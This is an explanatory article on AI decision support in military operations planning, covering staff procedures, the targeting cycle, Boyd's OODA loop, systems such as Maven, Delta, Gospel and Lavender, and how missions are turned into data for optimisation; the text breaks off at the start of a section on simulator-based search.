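# AI decision support in military operations planning: decision cycles, trust in machine recommendations and the limits of delegation

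## What is operations planning, and what does an AI decision support system do in it?

Operations planning is the work of turning a military headquarters' mission into orders that its units can carry out. A commander decides, and a staff of officers and soldiers gathers information, works out the options, tests them and writes up the result. Armed forces have used computers in this work for decades, at first mainly for calculation. More recently they have added artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search imagery for enemy equipment, estimate what an opponent will do next, draft plans and rank them. These are a kind of decision support system (DSS), which is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations that the person may accept or reject. The procedure around the software is much older than the AI, and it strongly affects how much the person really decides.

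### Staffs, commanders and levels of war

According to *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), the US Army Combined Arms Center's guide for staff officers in battalions, brigades and divisions, a staff helps the commander understand the situation, make and carry out decisions, control the operation and assess its progress. It also keeps other headquarters informed. The guide's introduction acknowledges that the staff's hard work may be "reversed by a commander's instinct".

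The commander has every right to do this. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, gives the orthodox view that the commander alone should be responsible for the decision and that making it is "largely an art and not a science". Software now does part of the staff's work in this process, but formally it takes over none of the commander's.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) describes planning as ranging from conceptual to detailed. Conceptual planning means understanding the problem, deciding on the end state and sequencing the operation in broad terms. Detailed planning means working out the scheduling, coordination and technical problems of moving, supplying and directing the force. Computers were first used for detailed planning, where the problems are numerical and people can check the answers.

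Soldiers also sort plans by level. Strategy sets the aims of a war and the means a country commits to them, operations are the campaigns that serve those aims, and tactics are the ways individual fights are fought. In the Gulf War of 1991, the US-led coalition's strategic aim was to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. At the operational level, its commanders held Iraqi attention on the coast and the Kuwaiti border while two corps swung through the desert to the west. At the tactical level, a single cavalry troop had to fight the Iraqi tanks it ran into there.

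Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the software the same way. Strategic uses include simulating scenarios and an opponent's likely responses. At the operational level, systems detect, validate and prioritise targets, and at the tactical level they report enemy positions in real time and suggest which weapon to use. Most of the public examples by September 2024 were operational or tactical, and few details were known about strategic uses.

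At every level, plans go wrong once the enemy starts to interfere with them, and subordinates then need guidance on what to do. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state wanted; the Army handbook adds the key tasks. Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge and finds it already destroyed. An order that said only "seize the bridge" would not tell the company commander what to do next. If the purpose was to get the brigade's tanks across the river by dawn, the commander should start looking for a ford, but if it was to stop the enemy from crossing, the job is already done.

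### The military decision-making process

The US Army's standard procedure for a staff with time to plan is the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes its seven steps in order.

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above, or the commander sees one coming. The staff collects maps, orders and intelligence, works out how much time it has, and sends a first warning order so that subordinate units can begin to get ready.
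2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the problem is. The handbook breaks this step into eighteen parts. Among other things, officers study the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population, separate the tasks that the higher order states from those it merely implies, and mark which of their beliefs are facts and which are assumptions. The commander does a separate analysis in parallel, which helps in judging the staff's, and then issues the initial intent.
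3. Course of action development. A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. The staff usually prepares several.
4. Course of action analysis, better known as the war game. Officers play each COA through against a colleague who plays the enemy, and write down where it breaks.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the COAs against its evaluation criteria, often in a table of weighted scores, and settles on a recommendation.
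6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the chosen plan up as an order, sends it out and briefs it.

The Marine Corps uses a similar procedure, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* adds detail on some of the middle steps. Among other tests, a COA must address all the tasks and differ from the other COAs, so that the commander has a real choice. The war game should produce "branches and sequels", meaning plans for what to do if events unfold differently and for what comes afterwards.

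The staff sets its evaluation criteria during mission analysis, the second step, before any COA exists. If officers chose the criteria later, they could pick ones that favoured the plan they already liked. A program that ranks COAs needs criteria too, and in a form it can compute, so somebody has to decide how much a day's delay counts against casualties or fuel.

Staffs do not always follow these steps in practice. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported a "significant loss of unit ability" to carry out a detailed MDMP over the previous decade. Units short of time were leaving out steps, and most trainers judged that this often made the outcome worse. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a new handbook from the same centre, again meant to reverse poor results in exercises, and reminded staffs that the process is more than a formality. Barton (2025),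 in *MDMP & Risk*, recalls two commanders who berated their staffs for treating a problem statement as just another slide. Barton's explanation is that the junior officers present had taken the MDMP for paperwork, when it is mainly an exercise in reducing risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, expects AI to speed up operations, generate more courses of action and reduce the mental load on commanders and staffs, while warning against too much faith in numerical measures. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, however, places great value on what people learn and understand while planning, because no plan predicts events well. If so, software that produces a finished plan saves hours of work but may also reduce that learning and understanding.

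### The targeting cycle

The MDMP produces a plan for a whole operation. Within that plan, a military uses the targeting cycle to select, check, approve, strike and reassess targets, which may be people, vehicles, buildings or networks. The cycle keeps repeating after the order has gone out.

US joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on what to attack and what to leave alone.
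2. Analysts develop targets. They find candidates, study what each one does for the enemy, vet the intelligence, check that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack, and put the list in order of priority.
3. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate both the effect and the likely harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them.
5. Units plan and carry out the strikes.
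6. Analysts assess the results and recommend whether to strike again.

For a target that appears unexpectedly, such as a moving missile launcher, crews and headquarters use a compressed version that soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Most of the work in targeting comes before anyone fires. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of it. This helps explain why AI systems were adopted early for this work, since sifting imagery and intercepted communications takes many people and much of it is repetitive. It also means that software can influence a strike long before an officer approves it.

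### Boyd's loop

Military writers explaining what AI will do for planning usually use a third description, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired in 1975 and spent the rest of his life giving briefings on how people win and lose conflicts. Air University Press published his 1987 slides in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018).

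Boyd started from air combat, where a pilot can choose when to fight if their aircraft can gain and lose energy faster than the opponent's and turn inside it. He generalised that, to win, a commander should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, "get inside" the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. The adversary then keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd wanted commanders to compress friendly time and stretch out the enemy's at the same time, until the enemy's system collapsed into confusion. They can do this both by improving their own observations and by obscuring the enemy's.

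Three of the four parts mean roughly what their names suggest. Observation is taking in information, decision is choosing, and action is carrying out the choice. Boyd defined the remaining part, orientation, as the images, views or impressions of the world that genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances produce in a person. He called it the *Schwerpunkt*, the German term for a focal point of effort, and ranked it above the other three because it governs how people carry out each of them. For example, two air-defence crews may interpret the same unidentified aircraft differently. A crew that has spent the night expecting an attack may see a bomber, while a crew on a quiet exercise may see an airliner that has wandered off course. Better radar would help both crews, but the difference in their interpretations comes from what they were expecting.

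Boyd's own diagram has more links between the four parts than a simple ring would. The 2018 book printed it with part cut off, but Air University's *Errata* shows all of it. Outside information and unfolding circumstances enter at observation. Arrows marked "feed forward" lead from there to orientation, then to decision, which Boyd also labels "hypothesis", and then to action, which he labels "test". Feedback from decision and action returns to observation, along with the results of acting on the world. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes back to observation, because what people believe governs where they look. The other skips decision and goes directly to action, as when a trained crew reacts to an ambush without weighing options.

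The usual picture shows four boxes in a circle, without these extra paths. Boyd's admirers tend to be impatient with it, but he is partly responsible for it. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a website about his ideas, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s and still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989. He drew the full version only in the 1990s, and *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the sketch to June 1995.

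Drawing the OODA loop as a circle implies that a faster lap is always better. The operations-research society INFORMS (2010) complains that people often reduce Boyd's ideas to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", a claim that needs evidence of its own. The circle also hides how a wrong belief can sustain itself. *Speed versus Quickness*, another commentary on Boyd, uses the term "incestuous amplification" for a loop in which orientation distorts what people observe, and gives targeting decisions in drone warfare as an example. An analyst who already believes that a compound houses fighters will tend to read each new visitor as one more fighter, so more footage makes the analyst more confident whether or not the belief is true.

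In a briefing on command and control, Boyd listed recent American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. He complained that the institutional response was more sensors, more communications, "more and better computers" and more fusion centres, all tied into one giant system. He preferred to give commanders and subordinates so much shared experience that they would form similar pictures of events and need to tell each other less. His complaint is hard to read as a verdict on AI, because he objected to hardware as a substitute for shared understanding and might well have welcomed a tool that improved that understanding. But armed forces often use his OODA loop to argue for the kind of investment he was criticising.

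Military use of the OODA loop has also changed what its second step, orient, means. For Boyd, orientation included a person's culture and history, but it has become data processing. In current military thinking, as Nadibaidze and colleagues describe it, a decision support system gathers and analyses data in the observe and orient phases and recommends a course of action in the decide phase, so that the whole cycle speeds up.

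### How well the three fit together

Boyd wrote that the OODA loop "can be thought of as being the C&C loop" (command and control), so it is fair to compare the two staff procedures with it.

| Part of the loop | MDMP | Targeting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Receipt of mission; collecting information | Finding and tracking candidates; damage reports |
| Orient | Mission analysis | Studying and vetting targets |
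| Decide | COA development, war game, comparison, approval | Setting priorities, matching weapons, approval |
| Act | Orders production; the fighting itself comes later | Strike |

The MDMP column is the more forced of the two. The loop describes a contest in which each side acts on its own picture of events while trying to spoil the other's. The MDMP is a staff procedure in which the enemy appears as a written estimate and as a colleague playing the enemy in the war game. Neither acts between working sessions as the real enemy can, so a headquarters can complete all seven steps without a fault and still issue its order too late. The procedure also ends with the order. *ATP 5-0.2-1* treats assessment as a continuous activity that guides planning, preparation and execution, but this feedback is outside the seven steps.

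The MDMP and Boyd also differ over how much people should write down. The MDMP makes nearly everything explicit, including assumptions, constraints, criteria and timelines. Boyd thought the best command systems relied largely on what went unsaid. Commander's intent fits both views, because it is an explicit statement that lets subordinates act later without asking. According to Hammond's introduction to Boyd's briefings, Boyd concluded that the German army had got this right and that intent was the key.

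Targeting fits the loop more closely, since it includes both an action and an assessment of the result. But the assessment mostly checks whether the strike had its intended effect. Checking whether the analysts were right about the target would provide the kind of feedback that corrects an orientation.

### What a decision support system is

Decision support is older than modern AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems adjust themselves to large amounts of data, and it is often hard for anyone to follow how they get from input to output.

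The same paper divides AI-based systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive types. Descriptive systems collect and organise data about what has happened. Predictive systems include the US National Security Agency's Skynet program, which reportedly scored people in Pakistan by searching their phone records for patterns typical of couriers for terrorist groups. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action or a weapon. One product may do all three, and an officer may not notice where description ends and recommendation begins, because even a map can include judgements, for example by showing some vehicles in red.

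A DSS produces information, and a person has to act before anything happens. Nadibaidze and colleagues follow the International Committee of the Red Cross in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The same image-recognition model could be used in either system. In a headquarters, it draws a box around a tank and an officer decides what to do about it, whereas an autonomous munition would attack on the basis of that detection alone.

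The line is clear in the definition but less clear in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that several systems may pass results to one another before a person sees any of them, and that even a logistics tool can have a "cascading effect" on later decisions about force. They are also wary of the word "support", since it assumes that the software helps. A person who approves every recommendation without reading it still satisfies the definition. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, can lead people to do this unintentionally.

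AI decision support systems rely mainly on three families of techniques, the oldest of which is optimisation. A planner specifies a quantity to minimise or maximise, the available choices and the limits on them, and an algorithm searches for the best combination. For example, a planner shipping a division overseas might minimise total days of lateness by choosing which cargo goes on which vessel, within the capacity of the ships and ports. The quality of the result depends on how well the planner specifies the problem. If lateness is the only thing measured, the best schedule may put a brigade's whole fuel supply on one ship, despite the risk of losing it all.

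Trained perception models, the second family, learn from examples. People label thousands of images, and training adjusts the model until its labels agree with theirs. It can then mark likely vehicles or buildings in new imagery, each with a confidence score. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, so there is no written rule to inspect. Accuracy may also drop when snow, camouflage or a new sensor makes the images unlike those in training. These models feed the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built US platform that combines data and supports targeting and planning.

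The newest family is large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and draft plans. Much of a staff's output is text, so an LLM can be used in almost every step of the MDMP, from reading the higher headquarters' order to writing the staff's own. It can also make false statements in well-written military prose.

The United States has been developing computer aids for military planning for decades. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, helped planners schedule the movement of troops and cargo around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and quickly redo the schedule when something changed. It went into regular use, and DARPA later said that the savings had repaid its spending on AI research over three decades. Deep Green, which DARPA began in about 2008, was meant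 to help with the commander's own part of the work. A commander would describe a COA by sketching and speaking, and a simulation would play out many possible futures from it. Another component would compare those futures with incoming reports so that the staff could plan ahead for the most likely ones. DARPA never fielded the complete system. The sketching interface survived as a separate tool, but the forecasting, which was the project's main purpose, did not reach units.

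## Which planning tasks do systems in service now perform?

The Maven Smart System began with drone video that the Pentagon had too few analysts to watch, whereas Deep Green's designers began with the commander's choice between plans. Maven has since gained other functions. In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team called Project Maven to apply computer vision to the footage, which by 2019 came to more than 4 million hours, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Intelligence units were using the results against the Islamic State by the end of 2017. Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor.

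Project Maven continues as a programme with several lines of work. It produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform often called simply Maven. Much of what the public knows about the platform appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS relied on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so many of the details come from people who built or bought the system.

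### Observe

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS, which cites Manson. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

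Automated detection helps mainly by covering more imagery than analysts can. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never watched. Even a mediocre detector is therefore useful, because it sends analysts to places where they would never have looked.

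Estimates of how accurately Maven detects objects vary widely. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that Frank Whitworth, while director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced image models for Maven, claimed that the models "meet or exceed" human performance. But in tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It also performed worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. Developers have since retrained the models, so the 60 percent figure is probably out of date.

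*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the platform, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. The soldiers presumably noticed because they were still looking closely at the images. An analyst can reject a wrong box, but if the software leaves a vehicle unmarked, somebody has to search the raw image to find it.

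### Orient

Before Maven, analysts compared the output of several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures sound more like an impression than a measurement, but other officials describe the same problem. Maven puts the sources on one map, which soldiers call a common operating picture.

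The software combines reports from different sources by aligning them in time and place, removing duplicates and correcting conflicts, according to two Chinese military writers in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its shift to AI"). Suppose a drone films a truck at 10:02 and a radar detects a moving object 300 metres away at 10:03. The software has to estimate whether these are the same truck and show one symbol or two. If it gets this wrong, the staff will see one truck too many or too few.

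Users can switch layers of data on and off, and Maven shows each person only what their role and clearance allow. They still have to work out what the symbols mean, such as whether a truck is supplying a missile battery and whether the unit may lawfully attack it. Having the evidence in one place makes this easier, but it is only part of what Boyd meant by orientation. Any mistake on the map also affects everyone who works from it.

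The Chinese writers also warn that recognition becomes less accurate under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and that the amount of output can overload a commander. They were writing for the official newspaper of a rival army and cite no particular test, although the loss of accuracy is consistent with how image models usually fail.

### Decide

Once an analyst has confirmed a detection, a Maven user can nominate it as a target. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrating this with a few mouse clicks and then moving the target to a screen for generating courses of action. Maven searches the area for aircraft, launchers and other forces that could make the strike and ranks them. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and selects one. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is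 revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this function the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and says it also considers which munition suits the target.

The courses of action that Maven generates are narrower than those in the MDMP, where a COA might be to take a town by attacking from the north while another unit blocks the road south. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven's as attack directions, munitions and similar details for the units making a strike. This work belongs mostly to the weapon-matching phase of the targeting cycle. Officials are right to say that Maven generates courses of action, but anyone who knows the term from the MDMP will take this as a much larger claim.

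Klare also reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Such ranking goes well beyond matching weapons to targets, since importance depends on the campaign's aims. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, rejects the idea that AI is picking the targets and describes targeting as a process. Both accounts can be true if the software orders the list and officers approve the entries. The ranking would still influence which targets the officers consider first, and perhaps which they never reach.

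### Act

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the target, the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. Users of the current platform can order a strike from the screen where they chose the weapon, then watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. Probasco describes a workflow in which the request first goes up the chain of command for approval.

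A person therefore gives the order that Maven transmits, so Maven still meets the definition of a decision support system. However, the step from recommendation to order has become very short.

Maven also stores damage assessments. According to Klare, it can review them and produce a new target list within minutes. Assessment remains a weak part of the targeting cycle despite this speed, because analysts who have mistaken a workshop for a weapons store will not discover the mistake from a report that the building has collapsed.

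### The language-model layer

Palantir connects large language models (LLMs) to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring the model Claude to classified networks, and Claude then became the LLM inside Maven. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He added that users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI and Google as suppliers, along with models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

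Officials have confirmed that Maven contains LLMs and which companies supply them, but have given fewer details of what the models do. A BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), described the Pentagon as using Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data. CSIS read Palantir documents that list tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building specialised assistants and helping staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, told Manson that LLMs can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

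If Batir is right, the language models now do some of the work that is hardest to check. An analyst can look at a yellow box and see whether there is a tank inside it, but can't confirm at a glance that a month of truck movements means the enemy is about to withdraw. Palantir's best-known demonstration of an assistant proposing battlefield options, from 2023, showed a made-up scenario with features that were then only planned, according to CSIS.

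### Routine use and trials

The tasks differ in how firmly they are established, and in who vouches for them.

| Task | Status in late 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Marking possible targets in imagery | Routine | Pentagon officials |
| Combining data on one map | Routine | Pentagon officials |
| Matching units and weapons to a target | Routine; used in Iran | Stanley, in public demonstrations and speeches |
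| Analysing intelligence with an LLM | In use, extent unclear | Officials name the suppliers; Palantir and former officials describe the tasks |
| Ranking targets by strategic importance | Reportedly in use | Klare |
| Force disposition, modelling and simulation | Expanding | Stanley |
| Generating COAs for larger operations | Trials | US Air Force, which tests such software in its DASH experiments |

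Palantir's documents also list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. The MDMP describes this kind of planning, but the public demonstrations mostly show targeting.

Stanley said that Maven is also moving into supply, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its munitions stocks. Later that month, Stanley said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but did not understand its data well enough to connect supply chains to a war lasting 90 or 180 days. His assessment seems to fit Maven as a whole, which is strongest at repetitive tasks centred on a visible object and weaker where staffs must work out what a campaign will need months later.

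### How widely the US military uses it

A five-year contract from May 2024 was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February.

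On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, directed the Pentagon in a memo to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, which makes it much harder to drop. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for 2027 to cover Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

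On 1 October, the Marine Corps opened Maven Smart System accounts to all authorised personnel, at any level, in the commands that its licence covers. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, found the order in an administrative message. The U.S. Army has asked senior instructors to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but learning when to doubt the output probably takes longer.

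These figures show how many people have access to Maven or use it in some way, but not how many use it for planning. A supply clerk who looks up fuel stocks once a month and an officer who nominates targets all day may each count as one user.

### What the speed claims measure

The best-known official figure is the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley said that Maven had helped the military do this. The count measures the output of an entire air force and navy, including their aircraft, missiles and bases. Neither Stanley nor the White House said how many of the targets Maven had detected, or how many the staffs could have handled without it. The total also does not separate out mistaken strikes, such as the one on a school in Minab. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what had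 been possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier number.

Sankar, who works for the company that sells the software, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. That would be less than 15 seconds per strike. Nobody can study a target in 15 seconds, so the claim is plausible only if other people have already checked the targets and the four hours cover matching them with weapons and aircraft.

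An older and more influential claim concerns the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Since 2020 the corps has developed its use of AI through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said in an August 2024 conference speech covered by MeriTalk that the series started with software that identified possible targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. Later exercises progressed from basic simulations to live firing at practice targets, and companies revised the software in 90-day cycles.

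Probasco gives clear numbers for the two staffs but does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of decisions that were correct. The research team interviewed people who had worked on the system and attended one development exercise in June 2023. This is good evidence about how the corps built Maven, the study's subject, but much weaker evidence about how well it performs.

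The Iraq cell also worked in a war, with a live enemy and civilians nearby, whereas the corps worked in exercises. The figure of 20 leaves out much of the labour behind the system. At least 21 companies helped develop it, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that thousands of people initially labelled and organised the data for Project Maven. Software probably saved staff much of the manual work of moving information between screens, but the comparison cannot show that 20 officers with Maven would do as well as 2,000 in another invasion.

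The corps also had a goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a cell of 20 dividing the work would have just over a minute. Probasco and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* both describe the goal as not yet achieved. Sandboxx later turned it into a claim about the software's output, writing that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes.

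### Systems elsewhere

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. It planned to start using the system within 30 days, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The purchase is official, but how much NATO staffs rely on the system is much less clear. Some alliance members had already practiced with the American version in a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

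Ukraine's Delta began with volunteers and is now a Ministry of Defence system, which the government openly confirms and promotes. It puts reports from drone crews, sensors, satellites and other sources on a digital map that units can open on ordinary devices. In 2025 the ministry said it had extended Delta to all levels of the armed forces, and that an AI tool called Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. The ministry's figure does not show how many detections were wrong. Delta and Avengers do routine work in the observe and orient parts of the loop, with far less money than Maven. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses another tool available to Ukraine, face-recognition software offered by Clearview AI. Clearview says it has 2 billion images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues consider the software's overall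 reliability unclear.

Israel's two best-known systems are Gospel and Lavender. The Israeli army described Gospel in 2023 as a tool that quickly produces target recommendations for a human analyst to check. Press reports say it mainly recommends buildings. Lavender became public in April 2024, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted six intelligence officers who said that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers are right, Lavender resembles the American Skynet program in that both used predictions about people to help decide whom to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot verify such accounts or say exactly where in the targeting process each system was used. Reporters and the army agree that intelligence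 staff used both systems during the war in Gaza.

Much less is public about China. Its armed forces have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps commanders understand a battle and choose between plans, but most specific accounts concern research. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that scientists at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" for computer war games and confined it to the laboratory. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Both are trials, and neither shows what a Chinese headquarters uses day to day. 中国军网 (China Military Online) has published much more detail about Maven, including American plans to connect it to each service's command systems, than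 about any Chinese equivalent.

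## How does a machine produce a course of action?

A headquarters receives its mission as prose, such as "open a supply route to the northern brigade by Friday". An officer can start work from that sentence, but somebody must turn it into data before a program can use it. The data must specify which units there are, where they can go, how long they have, what they must not do, and how to tell a good result from a bad one. Planners and programmers make many decisions during this conversion, before any algorithm runs.

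### Turning a mission into data

In COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory, each unit was a short record with an identification number, a type such as "Armor", a side and a pair of map coordinates. The terrain description was even shorter. It consisted of a river running from north to south, four named bridges and the coordinates of each bridge's exit. A plan was a list with one order for every unit.

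Such a record does not show how well a unit fights. Somebody has to quantify that too, and doctrine gives little help. The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat statistics, pointed out that the Army's 2014 planning manual provided no formal method for estimating combat power. Staffs relied largely on judgement, even though COA development starts with that estimate. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel, had tried to build leadership, morale, cohesion and surprise into a formula, but Gallitelli reports that South African mathematicians found discrepancies in it.

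The machine has to divide time into steps. A turn in a staff's war game might cover six hours, as in an example in *ATP 5-0.2-1*. A traffic jam that blocks a crossroads for forty minutes does not show up in a turn that long. Shorter steps would show it but require many more calculations.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that planners mean by a constraint. The first is a limit that software can check before anyone moves, such as closed airspace. The other two are caps on risk, one applied to the average over all situations and the other to each situation separately. Suppose a headquarters will accept a broken limit in at most 5 percent of missions, and that it faces two equally likely situations. A cautious plan never breaks a limit in the first situation but does so 10 percent of the time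 in the second. The average is 5 percent, so the plan passes under the first kind of cap. Under the second kind, it fails in the second situation, and the program has to recommend waiting there instead. In the paper's example, this stricter reading cuts the average score from 0.80 to 0.55. An officer who says "no more than 5 percent" may well not know that there are two readings, in which case the programmer picks one.

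Finally, the program needs a measure of success, normally a single number. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, wrote a scoring formula for a prototype planner at the US Army Cyber Institute, meant for small-unit leaders. In its test, destroying the enemy squad added 5 points and losing one's own subtracted 5. Each enemy death added 0.45, each friendly death subtracted 0.50, and moving closer to the enemy added tiny amounts. The simulated fight took place in a mock village, but the score included nothing about civilians.

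Planners tend to leave out what they cannot count. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major who taught the MDMP, even advises them to avoid non-quantifiable risks such as public sentiment or enemy resolve, because fighting affects these only indirectly. That is reasonable advice for a staff in a hurry, because the commander can still raise those risks. A program, however, treats anything missing from its score as zero. Counting the wrong thing is no better. Gallitelli recalls that the US measured progress in Vietnam by body counts, which units inflated to please their superiors. A later study of US commanders found that only 2 percent thought the count was an effective measure.

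### Mathematical optimisation

With the data in place, a planner who wants to use optimisation has to write the whole problem as equations. Suppose several depots supply several brigades. Let x_ij be the number of truckloads sent from depot i to brigade j, and t_ij the hours each one takes. The planner wants to minimise the total hours, Σ t_ij x_ij, while making sure that every brigade receives what it needs and no depot sends more than it holds. A standard algorithm then finds the best set of x values. For many such problems it can also prove that no better set exists, which none of the other three methods can normally do.

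The proof covers only the equations, which treat driving times as fixed, and an enemy who notices the convoys will change those times. An algorithm designed to save hours will also use up any slack, including the ten trucks that a human transport officer might have kept in reserve and needed on the second day.

Optimisation therefore suits detailed planning best, since the adversary has little influence over it. It can also reveal contradictions in the task itself. If the constraints cannot all be met at once, the algorithm reports that there is no solution, and the staff learns early that higher command has asked for too much.

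### Search with a simulator

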